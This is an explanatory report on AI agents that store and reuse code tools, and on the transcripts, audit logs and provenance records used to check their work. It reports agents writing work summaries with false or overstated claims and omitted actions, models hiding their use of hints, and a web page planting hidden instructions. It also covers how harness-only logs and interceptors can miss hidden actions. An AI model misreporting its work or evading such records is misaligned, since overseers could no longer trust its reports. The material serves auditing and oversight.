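The best evidence that agents reuse their own code comes from robotics. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents write Python programs that control robot arms, mostly in simulation. An agent has one or two hours to write, run and revise a program for a task, such as putting a banana in a bowl. The system then saves useful functions and written notes from the agent's best program in a library for later tasks. A separate judge runs the final program from ten starting positions that the agent has never seen.

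The experiment was designed to separate the effect of reusing tools from the effect of making extra attempts. In one condition, the agent kept its library from task to task. In another, it had the same amount of time per task but started each task with an empty library. In a third, it also had no library, but it split its time into three short attempts and the system kept the best one. The table shows the percentage of successful runs on RoboLab, the hardest set of simulated tasks, for the four models that completed all 105 tasks.

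| Model | Three short attempts, no library | One long session, no library | One long session, own library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 61.9 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 48.5 | 46.9 | 42.4 |
| Kimi-k3 | 6.4 | 30.1 | 51.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21.1 | 18.3 | 20.3 |

Kimi-k3 scored 22 points higher with its own library, while GPT-5.6-sol scored more than four points lower with its own. The difference seems to come from what each model saved. Kimi-k3 had saved general routines for gripping objects, such as one that finds the long axis of a banana and pinches across it. GPT-5.6-sol had mostly saved recipes for locating particular objects, and it kept adjusting old thresholds after they had failed in a new scene. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-sol the library that Opus had written, its score rose to 60.6%. With Kimi-k3's library it reached 55.7%, although Kimi-k3 is the weaker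 model when neither has a library. A model can therefore benefit from a weaker model's library if that library contains the right routines, although the web results might suggest otherwise.

Across five models and five sets of tasks, the library's benefit depended on how well the model did alone. The average gain was 0.9 points where the model already succeeded more than 80% of the time, 12.0 points where it succeeded between 30 and 80% of the time, and 3.0 points below that. A model that already succeeds on most tasks has little room to improve, and one that fails most of them rarely writes tools worth saving or reuses those it has saved. But a library can save time even when it doesn't improve the final score. On tasks with hidden hardware faults, Opus reached 96% on the validation tests within 30 minutes with its library and 75% without it.

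Some of the apparent benefit of a library was luck. Wang and colleagues looked at cases in which a model had failed a task completely in two runs without a library. A run with a library then had some success in 32.5% of comparisons, while a third run without one had some success in 22.5%. About two-thirds of the successes with a library would probably have happened if the agent had simply tried again, and the library accounts for the other ten percentage points.

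Reuse was frequent but uneven. During the first half of RoboLab, Opus's programs imported 202 different skills a total of 660 times, or just over three times each on average. The most successful function, which grips a bowl by its rim, appeared in 66 later programs. By the end, each of Opus's libraries held between 306 and 322 code skills, and a typical final program imported five of them.

The functions that remained useful were small and general. About half of Opus's RoboLab programs imported skills from an earlier simulator, mostly code for moving and gripping, while solutions to particular tasks rarely transferred. By analogy, a function that turns "1.234,50" into a number could be reused for the firm's bank statements and expense claims as well as its invoices, but one that finds the total on a particular supplier's invoices could not.

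A library can also preserve a mistake. In a variant of the experiment without a judge, one Opus run wrote a function to check whether the robot had placed an object correctly, but calibrated it on only 16 attempts. The function later reported success 699 times and was wrong in 91% of those cases. The robot stopped trying whenever the function reported success, so most of these attempts failed. The run saved the function's verdict as a fact in its notes, which carried over to every later session. The run's final score was 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two other runs with the same set-up.

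### Written skills need feedback

Evidence about written skills doesn't directly apply to programs, because a model can ignore or adapt bad advice, but a program runs as written. Lou and colleagues compared the two forms by turning SkillWeaver's functions into written guidance. GPT-5 did better with the guidance than with the callable functions or with neither. The functions were more useful to GPT-5-nano, presumably because it struggled to apply the guidance. A poor tool can therefore still contain knowledge that helps a strong model, if the model is free to disregard the faulty parts.

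The largest comparison of human-curated and agent-written skills is *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which covers 87 professional tasks, from cybersecurity to office work. The human-curated skills, some of which include scripts, raised the average success rate of 18 combinations of model and harness from 33.9% to 50.5%. On three of these combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills before attempting each task. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with using no skills.

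| Model and harness | Human-curated skills | Self-written skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | +24.8 | −11.5 |

Li and colleagues identified three causes from the transcripts. The agent sometimes never opened the skills it had written, writing them took effort away from the task, and some of them contained false information presented as certain. This is strong evidence against having a model write down what it thinks it knows before it has tried anything. The study did not test reuse, because the agent wrote each set of skills for a single task and had no later task where reusing them could make up for the effort of writing them.

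Skills improve when the model can test them. In *SkillEvolver*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a practice version of each of 83 SkillsBench tasks and kept the original for the final test. Four agents attempted the practice task in different ways, and another agent compared the successes with the failures and wrote a skill. Four new agents then tried the practice task with the skill installed, and their failures guided a revision. A separate reviewer rejected skills that copied details from the practice task or that agents were likely to overlook. With Claude Opus 4.6, success on the final tests was 29.9% without skills, 43.6% with human-curated ones, 48.2% after one round of this process and 56.9% after two.

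Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, used the same practice tasks with a newer model, GPT-6 Luna. Their system can test up to four candidate revisions of each skill, and it also improves the written procedure that it follows when revising skills. The results on the 83 tasks were:

| Skills available to the agent | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Self-written, without practice | 42.9 |
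| SkillEvolver | 54.5 |
| Skill∞, without improving its own procedure | 55.9 |
| Human-curated | 56.4 |
| Skill∞ | 60.7 |

Skill∞ also beat the human-curated skills when Tao and colleagues changed the model or the harness, but SkillEvolver's clear lead over skills made by people disappeared with the newer model.

The conditions favoured Skill∞, which had a practice version of every test task and an automatic checker that scored each attempt. The agent revising the skill could also read the practice tasks' tests and reference solutions. People wrote the human-curated skills independently of the benchmark, for a whole class of problems. It is fairer to say that skills tuned to a particular job, with plenty of feedback, can beat general skills written by experts.

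For a recurring job, though, that is often what a firm wants. Last month's invoices serve as practice versions of next month's, and the rows the bookkeeper typed out serve as the reference solutions. However, on the finance and economics tasks, the closest to bookkeeping, Skill∞ scored 26.7%, below the 28.9% without skills and the 37.8% with human-curated ones. There were only nine such tasks, so the gap between Skill∞ and no skills amounts to one attempt in 45.

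In at least one case, the improvement came largely from code. Agents with the initial skill failed every time they had to export the parts of a 3D scene as separate files. Practice showed that they were putting some shapes in the wrong group and the wrong place. Skill∞ added a script that does the export correctly, with instructions for using it, and all five test attempts succeeded. Tao and colleagues do not report how much of the overall gain came from scripts and how much from instructions.

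Making a skill takes many tokens. Skill∞ used 8.7 million input tokens per skill, mostly cached text that providers bill at a lower rate, and SkillEvolver used 8.1 million in the same set-up. In the earlier experiment with Opus 4.6, an agent with a SkillEvolver skill used about 82,000 fewer tokens per attempt than an agent without one. At that rate, a skill would need roughly 100 uses to save as many tokens as it took to make, though this estimate is rough because it combines figures from two models. If a skill is used less often, only better results can justify making it. Neither study measured whether a skill helps with a different task, and Zhang and colleagues explicitly leave that question open.

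### When to keep a tool

The experiments support keeping a program when the job recurs in nearly the same form, someone can supply correct answers to test it against, and writing new code each time is still unreliable, slow or expensive. Amazon's alarms met all these conditions, and the firm's invoices also meet them if the bookkeeper labels some. A program is also worth keeping if a cheaper model can run it in place of an expensive one.

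Writing fresh code is better for one-off tasks, for websites or file formats that change often, and for tasks that a model already completes nearly every time at little cost. More tasks will fall into this last group as models improve.

A stored tool can be preferable to fresh code even when both are equally accurate. An agent that rewrites parse_invoice every month might deduct an early-payment discount in June and ignore it in July, and both versions could look reasonable. A stored function would treat the two invoices alike, so the bookkeeper would need to check the rule only once. None of these experiments measured this consistency, although in accounting it may matter more than a point or two of accuracy.

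To find out whether its own library helps, the firm could process the same new invoices under four conditions:

| Condition | What the agent may use | What a gain over fresh code would show |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh code | Nothing stored | (the baseline) |
| Extra attempts | Nothing stored, but as large a budget as the stored tool has used | The value of trying more often |
| Example only | The stored code, to read but not to run or copy | The value of imitation |
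| Stored tool | The stored code, to run | The value of the library as a whole |

The budget for extra attempts should include a share of the cost of making, testing and finding the stored tool. Suppose that out of 300 invoices, fresh code gets 282 right, extra attempts get 291 and the stored tool gets 292. The tool seems to have prevented ten errors compared with fresh code, but extra attempts prevented nine without it. The firm should then decide on cost, speed and consistency. It should also repeat each condition a few times, since a difference of one invoice could easily be chance.

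The firm can count reuse with less effort, by recording how many separate tasks used each tool and how many of the results the bookkeeper accepted. It should look at the counts for each tool, because an average would hide the pattern that Wang and colleagues found, in which a few functions account for much of the use. Frequent use doesn't prove that a tool helps, because an agent can call a bad function every day. To test whether a tool helps, the firm could switch it off for a random selection of invoices and compare the errors and the time taken with those for the other invoices.

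## What a transcript of the agent's work must record

The firm needs a record of each run to count how often its agents use parse_invoice or to find out why a ledger row is wrong. The main record is the transcript, which lists in time order what an agent received, produced and did during one run. The same work also produces three other records that are easy to mistake for a transcript.

### Four accounts of the same work

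| Account | Who or what writes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The harness | The agent ran the function on 31 invoices at 16:11, and it returned 94 rows |
| System log | Software outside the harness, such as the ledger's database | The agent's account added 92 rows at 16:14 |
| Summary | The model, when it finishes | "I entered all 31 invoices and checked the totals" |
| Explanation | The model, before or after it acts | "I searched for the amount due because some invoices also show a subtotal" |

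In this example, the database added two fewer rows than the function returned, but the agent's summary omits this. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, sorts information about an agent's work by its origin. Software captures some of it as events happen, a person or a model infers some of it afterwards, and the agent declares the rest. A model's stated reasoning is a declaration, and it may not match the computation that produced the model's answer.

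People mostly read the agent's final message, which omits much of what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final messages with their action logs, using a collection of 5,851 real sessions. A final message referred to about one action in eleven, and a model that read only the message could reconstruct about a fifth of the log. Some omission is expected because a summary should be short, but the messages were no fuller in sessions that later needed human correction.

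Even a correct summary can be too vague to check. In a case from *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), an agent reported that it had tested its work with a fake database program. The full record showed two scripts with different jobs, but the report did not identify them. Judges could answer a question about the scripts from the record but not from the report.

Summaries also contain false claims. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected, 69% overstated the agent's success. One agent said it had repaired a database's setup, but its routine discarded every command because each began with a comment. Dealing with such a problem took an average of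 4.3 more messages from the user and 13 minutes of the agent's time. This study and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's draw on the same collection of programming sessions, most of them with Claude Code, so the rates may differ for other agents and for office work.

A transcript makes it possible to check a summary automatically. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 419 reports along with the records of the work. When they only asked it to find unfaithful claims, it scored about 80% on a measure that gives faithful and unfaithful reports equal weight. When they gave it a procedure specifying which kinds of error to look for, it scored 93%.

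### The questions an investigator asks

Suppose parse_invoice's mistake with American dates got past its admission test. In September the bookkeeper notices a July purchase listed under February in the ledger. To find the cause, she needs to know who requested the work, what the agent saw, which model and settings it used, what code it wrote and ran, what changed, who approved it and what failed.

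A log can mention an action without recording enough to reconstruct it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that lists a database query but omits its text and result. Missing fields can also make a rule impossible to check. If a rule π depends on a field f, and no relevant step in the record L contains f, then π(L) = ⊥, meaning nobody can tell from the record whether the agent followed the rule, however many other events it contains. For example, if the firm requires the bookkeeper to approve each version of a tool before it is used for the ledger, the entry "parse_invoice approved" cannot show whether the agent complied, because it omits the version.

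The same applies to approvals of single actions. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that sends an email after a user confirms it in a chat window. The firm's policy requires a separate server to issue an approval that names the recipient and identifies the attachment. The server has no such approval for this email, so sending it broke the policy. The chat log can't replace the approval, because it shows only that someone using that account confirmed something.

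The table below lists a minimum set of details to record when an agent makes a tool and when the tool is called later. It identifies files by their content hash, a short code computed from a file's bytes that changes if any byte changes.

| Question | What to record | Making parse_invoice, 30 June | One later call, 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which run was it? | An identifier, and the start and end times | Run 0630-4, 16:02 to 16:19 | Run 0731-2, call 17, 09:14:07 to 09:14:09 |
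| Who requested it? | The person or program, and the full request | The bookkeeper: "Enter June's invoices and keep the function" | The bookkeeper: "Enter July's invoices" |
| What did the agent see? | Instructions, search results and files, with hashes | The firm's instructions, a library with no invoice tool, and three European suppliers' invoices | The firm's instructions, the description of parse_invoice and the path to 1043.pdf |
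| Which model and settings? | Exact versions of the model and harness, and settings that affect the result | Model 5.2, harness 4.1, up to five attempts | Model 5.2, harness 4.2 |
| What code ran? | Every draft that ran, the final hash and the dependencies | Drafts 1 to 3, with draft 3 stored as a41c…, and PDF library 2.8 | parse_invoice a41c… and PDF library 2.8 |
| What went in and came out? | Exact inputs and outputs | 31 invoices in, 94 rows out | 1043.pdf (77e0…) in, one row out, dated 2026-02-07, total 480.00 USD |
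| What happened inside? | Files, commands, connections and calls to other tools | Downloaded the PDF library and read the invoices | Read 1043.pdf and ran a text extractor, with no connections |
| What changed? | The state before and after | 92 new ledger rows and one new tool | One new ledger row, number 8812 |
| Who approved it? | The person, the time and exactly what they approved | The bookkeeper approved the rows at 16:13 and a41c… on 1 July | Covered by the approval of a41c… |
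| What failed? | Errors, retries, skipped steps and rejected actions | A missing library, the amount "1.234,50", a subtotal taken as the total, and two rows that the ledger rejected as duplicates | No error reported |

From the July entry, the bookkeeper finds the PDF, which shows 07/02/2026, and the row, which is dated 2026-02-07. The function therefore misread the date, and nobody mistyped it afterwards. The June entry suggests why. All three sample invoices came from European suppliers, so none of them contradicted the assumption that the day comes first.

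*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends also recording the plans that the agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. It also asks developers for an interface in which users can inspect what the agent did. Rejected plans can be useful, but the record should label them as the agent's own account. When the harness writes each entry matters too. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, describes an audit trail with entries before an action, after it and on any error. If the harness wrote only after an action finished, a call that crashed the whole system might leave no trace.

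### Hidden actions inside a tool call

When an agent writes throwaway code, the transcript contains the code, so a reader can see what it would do. A call to a stored tool may leave just one line:

```
parse_invoice("invoices/2026-07/1043.pdf")
```

This line would look the same whether the function read the file locally, sent it to a text-recognition service or saved a copy in the invoice folder. It would also look the same if somebody had replaced the function's code the day before. A useful record of the call identifies the code that ran and lists the actions inside it:

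```
call 17     parse_invoice, version a41c…
  input     invoices/2026-07/1043.pdf  (hash 77e0…)
  17.1      read 1043.pdf
  17.2      ran the text extractor on 1043.pdf
  17.3      wrote and deleted a temporary text file
  output    1 row, total 480.00 USD
  network   no connections
```

If parse_invoice called a second stored tool, the transcript would need a separate entry for that call, including the second tool's version. Otherwise, a fault in the second tool would look like a fault in parse_invoice.

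### OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, represents this nesting with spans. A span is a timed record of one operation, linked to the operation that started it. Standard names let different companies' tools read the same record. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends naming the span for a model call after the operation and the requested model, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, reports that the conventions now also describe planning, tool execution and MCP calls. An agent can pass its current span's identifier to an MCP server, so that the server's actions appear under the call that caused them.

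The conventions may still change, as their official status is still "Development", though they now have their own repository. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.39 added MCP, and version 1.41 required the name of a tool-execution span to include the tool's name. Some agents already use the conventions. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, reports that Claude Code can send out records that include the conversation, the model and the tool's name. Honeycomb also advises developers to copy a tool's error status to the span that called it, so that a failure deep inside a run is visible at a higher level of the trace.

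OpenTelemetry does not record a full transcript by default, because recording the text of prompts and responses is optional. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, a course page, notes that the standard recommends keeping such content elsewhere and storing a reference to it. Without that content, the July record would show that parse_invoice ran for two seconds, but not which date it returned. The tool's name does not identify its version, so the firm should also record the content hash in every span for a stored tool.

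### The Agent Execution Record

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes a format called the Agent Execution Record, which combines the agent's own account with events that other software captures. Its main example is an agent that investigates a database failure.

The agent's account consists of structured files:

- The envelope identifies what triggered the run, the versions of the agent, model and prompt, the authority under which the agent acts, and the documents that entered its context.
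- The plans file holds every version of the plan and points to the step that led to each revision.
- The steps file gives an intent, the tool calls, an observation and an inference for each step.
- The verdict gives the conclusion, the agent's confidence, the steps that support the conclusion and the alternatives it rejected.

In the example, the agent first checks whether the database's network name works. It then discovers that one of the servers is not accepting connections, revises its plan, and finds that the server ran out of memory. Vispute and Kadam want the agent to state its intent at each step because a reader often can't work it out later. An agent may check the same server in two runs, once because it comes next on a list and once because an error message pointed to it. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that an agent may still make up a tidy reason.

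Three interceptors capture what the agent does. One sits between the agent and each MCP server and logs every request and response. Another logs each shell command before it runs, and the third watches for files that the agent creates, changes or deletes. The agent can read these logs but cannot alter them. After the run, a separate program called the reconciler compares them with the agent's account. A captured call that is missing from the account is a hidden action, and a reported call with no captured counterpart is a fabrication. The reconciler also compares the tools' names and inputs, which could catch an agent that reports a search in Montreal when its call specified Ashburn. It then gives the run a fidelity score between 0 and 1.

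Vispute and Kadam have not yet published measured fidelity scores, so nobody knows how often the reconciler would find a discrepancy or raise a false alarm. The interceptors also seem to miss some actions that stored tools can take. For example, parse_invoice could use a Python library to send a PDF to an outside server without making an MCP call, running a new shell command or changing a file. The firm could close this gap by routing all the sandbox's network traffic through a proxy that keeps its own log.

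The format also allows what the researchers call mock replay, in which a new model works through an old case but receives the recorded tool outputs instead of contacting live systems. The firm could use this before changing models to see whether the new one would handle last month's difficult invoices the same way.

### LEDGER: from a claim to its evidence

A reviewer with a complete record still has to find the few entries that bear on a particular claim. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that helps with this. The system runs beside an ordinary session of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It saves data at fixed points, such as before and after each tool use, and keeps a copy of the transcript.

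LEDGER then arranges the session in three layers. Conventional code extracts the records, such as messages, tool calls and results. A model groups these into units of work, such as a command with its output, and the units into phases, such as inspecting the data or testing the result. The model also adds links, each labelled "frames", "uses", "produces", "informs", "checked by" or "supports". A reviewer can start from the agent's final claim, follow the links to a table or a test, and open the original records behind it. For parse_invoice, the reviewer could start from the claim "all totals match" and look for a check that compares each total with its rows.

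Kim and colleagues demonstrate LEDGER on two sessions. In one, an agent analysed air-quality data. LEDGER linked the agent's findings to its plot and tables, and showed that the first script had failed because of a missing software package. In the other, an agent added a route-finding function to a software library. After the function passed its first tests, the agent noticed that it needed to handle missing points on the route, and added a fix and another test. In its final message, the agent mentioned a single passing test run, but LEDGER's graph showed which test covered which part of the function.

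Kim and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers worked faster or found more errors with LEDGER. The model that builds the graph can also group or link records wrongly, so a missing link may be the model's mistake rather than the agent's. The researchers therefore keep the original records visible and treat the graph as an aid to finding them.

### Does a full transcript make an agent accountable?

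The claim that it does rests on four premises: the record is complete, it is true, people can understand it, and somebody reads it.

It is hard to tell from a transcript alone whether it is complete, because the harness usually writes all of it. *Hearsay* (2026) reports that the harness was the only writer in all sixteen agent frameworks it examined. The best reader in the study noticed only half of the researchers' alterations to the records. Cryptographic protection against later editing cannot reveal an event that the harness never wrote down. Zhao cites an experiment from the same project in which this kind of protection flagged none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28.

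Zhao also proves the general point. Suppose two versions of March are identical, except that in one the agent sent an extra, unapproved email and did not log it. The agent's log is the same in both, so no check of that log alone can establish that every email had approval. One proven violation refutes the claim, but confirming it requires an independent record that would have shown any violation. The firm already has such a record in the log of its ledger database. It should check that every row in the database matches a call in the transcript, and that every row the agent tried to add reached the database. This check would have revealed the two rows that the agent's summary left out.

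The second premise, that the record is true, is weakest for the model's explanations. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes an experiment in which Chen and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models hints, and the models disclosed using them in well under 20% of cases. Chen and colleagues concluded that reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour but cannot rule it out. Those models are now old, but more recent work also finds gaps between reasoning and behaviour. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), agents generally carried out the decisions they stated but often failed to reach the right conclusion from their own reasoning. The measured rate of mismatch between stated and actual decisions varied about tenfold depending on the method used to extract the decision from the text, so it is hard to interpret a single rate without knowing that method.

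Summaries can also describe what the agent planned instead of what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that reports drifted towards the plan as the agent departed from it, though they did not generally resemble the plan more than the actions. If the bookkeeper's agent planned to compare every total and then skipped some, its summary might still mention the comparison. The record should keep such statements because they show what the model told the user, but an investigator should not accept them as proof of what it did or why.

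The other two premises depend on people. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich review earlier studies in which participants found basic action logs cumbersome to check. An interface designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. In another study, seventeen developers said they relied mostly on spot checks and rules of thumb. Spot checks, like a handful of labelled cases, easily miss uncommon errors. The firm would do better to compare its records automatically and have the bookkeeper check the calls where they disagree.

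Even a record that met all four conditions would not settle who should answer for the February entry. It could show that the bookkeeper approved version a41c…, but not whether she understood how it read dates. A transcript is necessary evidence for holding someone accountable, as Nian and colleagues argue, but the firm must also decide in advance who is responsible for what.

### Secrets, retention and cost

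Anyone who can open a full transcript of the invoice run can read suppliers' names, bank details and prices, and possibly a password that the agent used to reach the ledger. The harness should replace passwords and access keys with labels before it writes the transcript. It can store each PDF once, under tighter access rules, and put only the file's hash in the transcript. However, a hash does not hide a short value such as a bank account number, because an attacker can hash every possible number and look for a match.

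Removing too much makes the record useless. If the harness deleted all dates and amounts, nobody could investigate the February entry. The firm could keep the fields it needs for its checks and delete the rest of the conversation sooner. Some of the data may be about individuals, such as a supplier who trades under his own name, and EU data protection law does not allow a firm to keep personal data for longer than it needs.

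Default settings may delete records too early. Vispute and Kadam's software keeps 50 runs or 14 days of runs by default, unless a user marks a run for longer storage. The 14-day limit would delete the record of how the agent made parse_invoice before the function's second monthly use. The firm should keep that record while it uses the function, and afterwards for as long as anyone might question the rows the function produced.

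Storage need not cost much, but the format makes a difference. Some systems save a checkpoint after every step that repeats the whole run so far. If a run has n steps and each adds s kilobytes, the checkpoints take up:

**s(1 + 2 + … + n) = sn(n + 1) / 2**

If each of n steps adds s kilobytes, a log that records only new events takes up sn kilobytes. Checkpoints that each save the whole history take up (n + 1)/2 times as much, which is 5.5 times for ten steps and 50.5 times for a hundred. Vispute and Kadam estimate that an imagined ten-step run would need about 560 kilobytes of checkpoints, compared with 25 to 130 kilobytes in their format. At 130 kilobytes each, 300 runs a month would need only 39 megabytes.

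Recording the events takes little time. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls, while a model's response typically takes 1 to 30 seconds.

### The EU AI Act's logging duties

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19, as published in 2024, requires providers, which develop these systems or have them developed, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Other laws, especially on personal data, can change these periods.

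None of these duties applies yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives two dates, which a 2026 amendment postponed:

| Systems | Examples | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | Selecting job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | Safety components of toys or lifts | 2 August 2028 |

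Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026, the only harmonised standard published for high-risk systems covered quality management. Zhao reports that the international and European logging standards were both nearly complete in September. Article 12 does not specify which records would prove a claim, such as that a person approved every action.

Entering suppliers' invoices is not one of the uses in Annex III, so the firm's agent would normally fall outside these duties. If the firm also used an agent to rank job applicants, with a stored tool that scored their CVs, it would probably have to keep that agent's logs from December 2027. A company that hosts the harness may hold some of those logs, so the firm's contract should give it access to them.

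## Provenance records: tracing a stored tool to its origin

A transcript covers one run, but a stored tool's history spans many. An agent wrote parse_invoice during a run in June. The tool passed its tests, the bookkeeper approved it, and it has produced ledger rows ever since. A provenance record covers this whole history by listing the materials, steps and people behind an artifact and connecting them with typed links, such as "used" or "derived from". The bookkeeper can use it to trace a wrong row back to its cause or to find everything a bad source may have affected.

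Suppose that parse_invoice has a source that doesn't appear in its own transcript. On 9 June the bookkeeper asked the agent to list the VAT rates in the suppliers' countries. The agent copied them from a web page into the firm's instructions, which the agent reads at the start of every run. On 30 June it copied the rates from the instructions into parse_invoice, which uses them when an invoice shows only prices that include tax. The transcript of 30 June contains the hash of the instructions, but the web page appears only in the transcript of 9 June.

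### The W3C model

The standard vocabulary for such links is W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), from the organisation that sets technical standards for the web. It has three kinds of node:

- An **entity** is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a web page or a printed invoice. If a file changes, the new version can be a separate entity.
- An **activity** takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent's run, a test and an approval are all activities.
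- An **agent** bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent. It can be a person, an organisation or running software, so the bookkeeper counts as one too.

The table gives the main links for parse_invoice. The last column gives the evidence for each link.

| From | Link | To | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 0609-1 | used | The web page (saved copy, c3f8…) | Harness log |
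| VAT table in the firm's instructions (5d02…) | generated by | Run 0609-1 | Harness log |
| VAT table | derived from | The web page | The rates match |
| Run 0630-4 | used | The request, three sample invoices, the firm's instructions, PDF library 2.8 and model 5.2 | Harness log |
| Run 0630-4 | associated with | The firm's AI agent, which acted on behalf of the bookkeeper | Harness log |
| parse_invoice (a41c…) | generated by | Run 0630-4 | Harness log |
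| parse_invoice | derived from | VAT table | The rates match |
| Admission test | used | parse_invoice and the labelled invoices | Test report |
| Approval on 1 July, by the bookkeeper | used | parse_invoice and the test report | Signed approval |
| Run 0731-2 | used | parse_invoice and invoice 1043 (77e0…) | Harness log |
| Ledger row 8812 | generated by | Run 0731-2 | Ledger database |

In the model, acting on someone's behalf counts as delegation. The person who delegates keeps some responsibility for the outcome, but the link does not specify how much.

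"Derived from" is a stronger claim than "used". W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. Painting used that paint, but the finished picture does not derive from it. Similarly, the June run used all of the firm's instructions, but only the VAT table went into the code. The standard does not specify how to establish a derivation, so the firm has to decide what evidence it will accept. Here the evidence is that the same rates appear in the table and the code.

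### Two queries

All the links in the table point from a result to its sources. If x →* y means that a chain of links leads from x to y, the two most useful queries are:

**Sources(x) = {y : x →* y}**

**Affected(x) = {y : y →* x}**

To find out what parse_invoice came from, the bookkeeper starts at version a41c… and follows the links. They lead to run 0630-4, and from there to her request, the three sample invoices, the PDF library, the model and the firm's instructions. The VAT table in the instructions leads back to run 0609-1 and the web page. The test and the approval do not appear among the sources because they used the finished function and contributed nothing to it. To find them, she has to follow the links in the other direction, to activities that used a41c….

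Now suppose the VAT rates on the web page turn out to be wrong. The bookkeeper can follow the "derived from" links to parse_invoice and check the rows for which the function applied a rate. If it has processed 95 invoices since June, and 14 of them showed only prices that include tax, she has to check those 14. Row 8812 is also linked to the web page, but it is not among them because the American supplier charged no VAT. Its wrong date has a different cause.

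If the page was malicious, the list is much longer. The page might have contained hidden text with other instructions for the agent, and such text can change an agent's behaviour without leaving a recognisable trace in its output. The bookkeeper then has to follow every "used" and "generated by" link and suspect everything the agent produced after reading the page on 9 June. If the hidden text got into the firm's instructions, she must also suspect every later run, including all 95 invoices and any other tool written since.

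She can narrow this down by reading what the page contained, but only if the harness saved a copy, since the page's owner can remove the hidden text after the agent has read it.

### Influence and support

*From Agent Traces to Trust*, the survey of agents' records by Wang and colleagues, distinguishes what influenced an agent's work from what justified it. It defines nine relations in four groups that require different kinds of evidence.

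| Relations | How to establish them | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use, generate, update | Read the harness's log | Run 0630-4 used three sample invoices |
| Derive | Compare the contents | The VAT rates in the code match the table |
| Trigger, depend on | Remove the source and run the step again | Without the German invoice, the agent writes no rule for decimal commas |
| Support, contradict, invalidate | Judge whether one content justifies or rules out the other | An invoice dated 07/15/2026 contradicts the rule that the day comes first |

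The harness can sometimes log a trigger directly, for example when it automatically repeats a step after an error. Claiming that the model's action depended on a document always requires an inference, because a log can record that the document was in the model's context but not whether the model would have acted differently without it.

The date error in parse_invoice shows why the distinction matters. The three European sample invoices influenced the agent's decision to read the day first, so the provenance record would correctly list them as sources. But they do not show that every supplier writes dates that way. A graph that records only influence can therefore make a wrong rule look well supported.

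More detailed logging would not have helped. Wang and colleagues recommend logging ordinary steps and spending the rest of the budget on the ability to rerun steps with a source removed and on a consistent procedure for judging support. The firm could judge support simply by asking the bookkeeper whether the samples represent all its suppliers.

Wang and colleagues also found that none of the agent systems they compared reported signing its traces or making changes to them detectable. This may partly reflect which works they included, because they found them by following citations from fifteen starting works. Some systems do protect their records, such as Aegis, which signs a record of each tool call. But the finding fits the purpose of most tracing software, since developers use it to debug their own agents and have little reason to falsify the traces.

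### PROV-AGENT

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C provenance model to cover prompts, model calls and agents' tools. Once a developer adds one line above a tool's code, the software records the inputs and outputs of every call to that tool. A wrapper around the language model records each prompt and response with the model's name and settings. If a tool calls the language model, the record links the two calls.

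The researchers, at two US national laboratories, designed it for work such as controlling a metal 3D printer, where a print can have thousands of layers. Sensors measure each layer of metal, and a physics simulation scores the possible settings for the next one. GPT-4o then chooses a setting, taking its earlier choices into account, so one bad choice can affect the layers above it. An engineer who finds a suspicious choice can query backwards to the prompt, the scores and the original sensor data, or forwards to all the later layers that depended on it.

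Souza and colleagues demonstrated these queries on a workflow that imitates the printer's, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was not finished. The demonstration does not show how often the recorded links are right or how much time they save an investigator. The first version of the software recorded only an agent's name and identifier. The format has a field for each tool's version, which is one of the most important fields for a generated tool, but the software did not yet fill it in.

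### What hashes, signatures and logs prove

A provenance record is of little use in a dispute if the firm could have edited it beforehand. Several techniques make such edits detectable.

The simplest provenance record is a content hash. If the hash of the stored function is still a41c…, the file is identical to the one the bookkeeper approved. But anyone who can replace both the file and the recorded hash can defeat the check.

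A hash chain protects a whole sequence of entries. Each entry's hash covers the entry itself and the hash before it:

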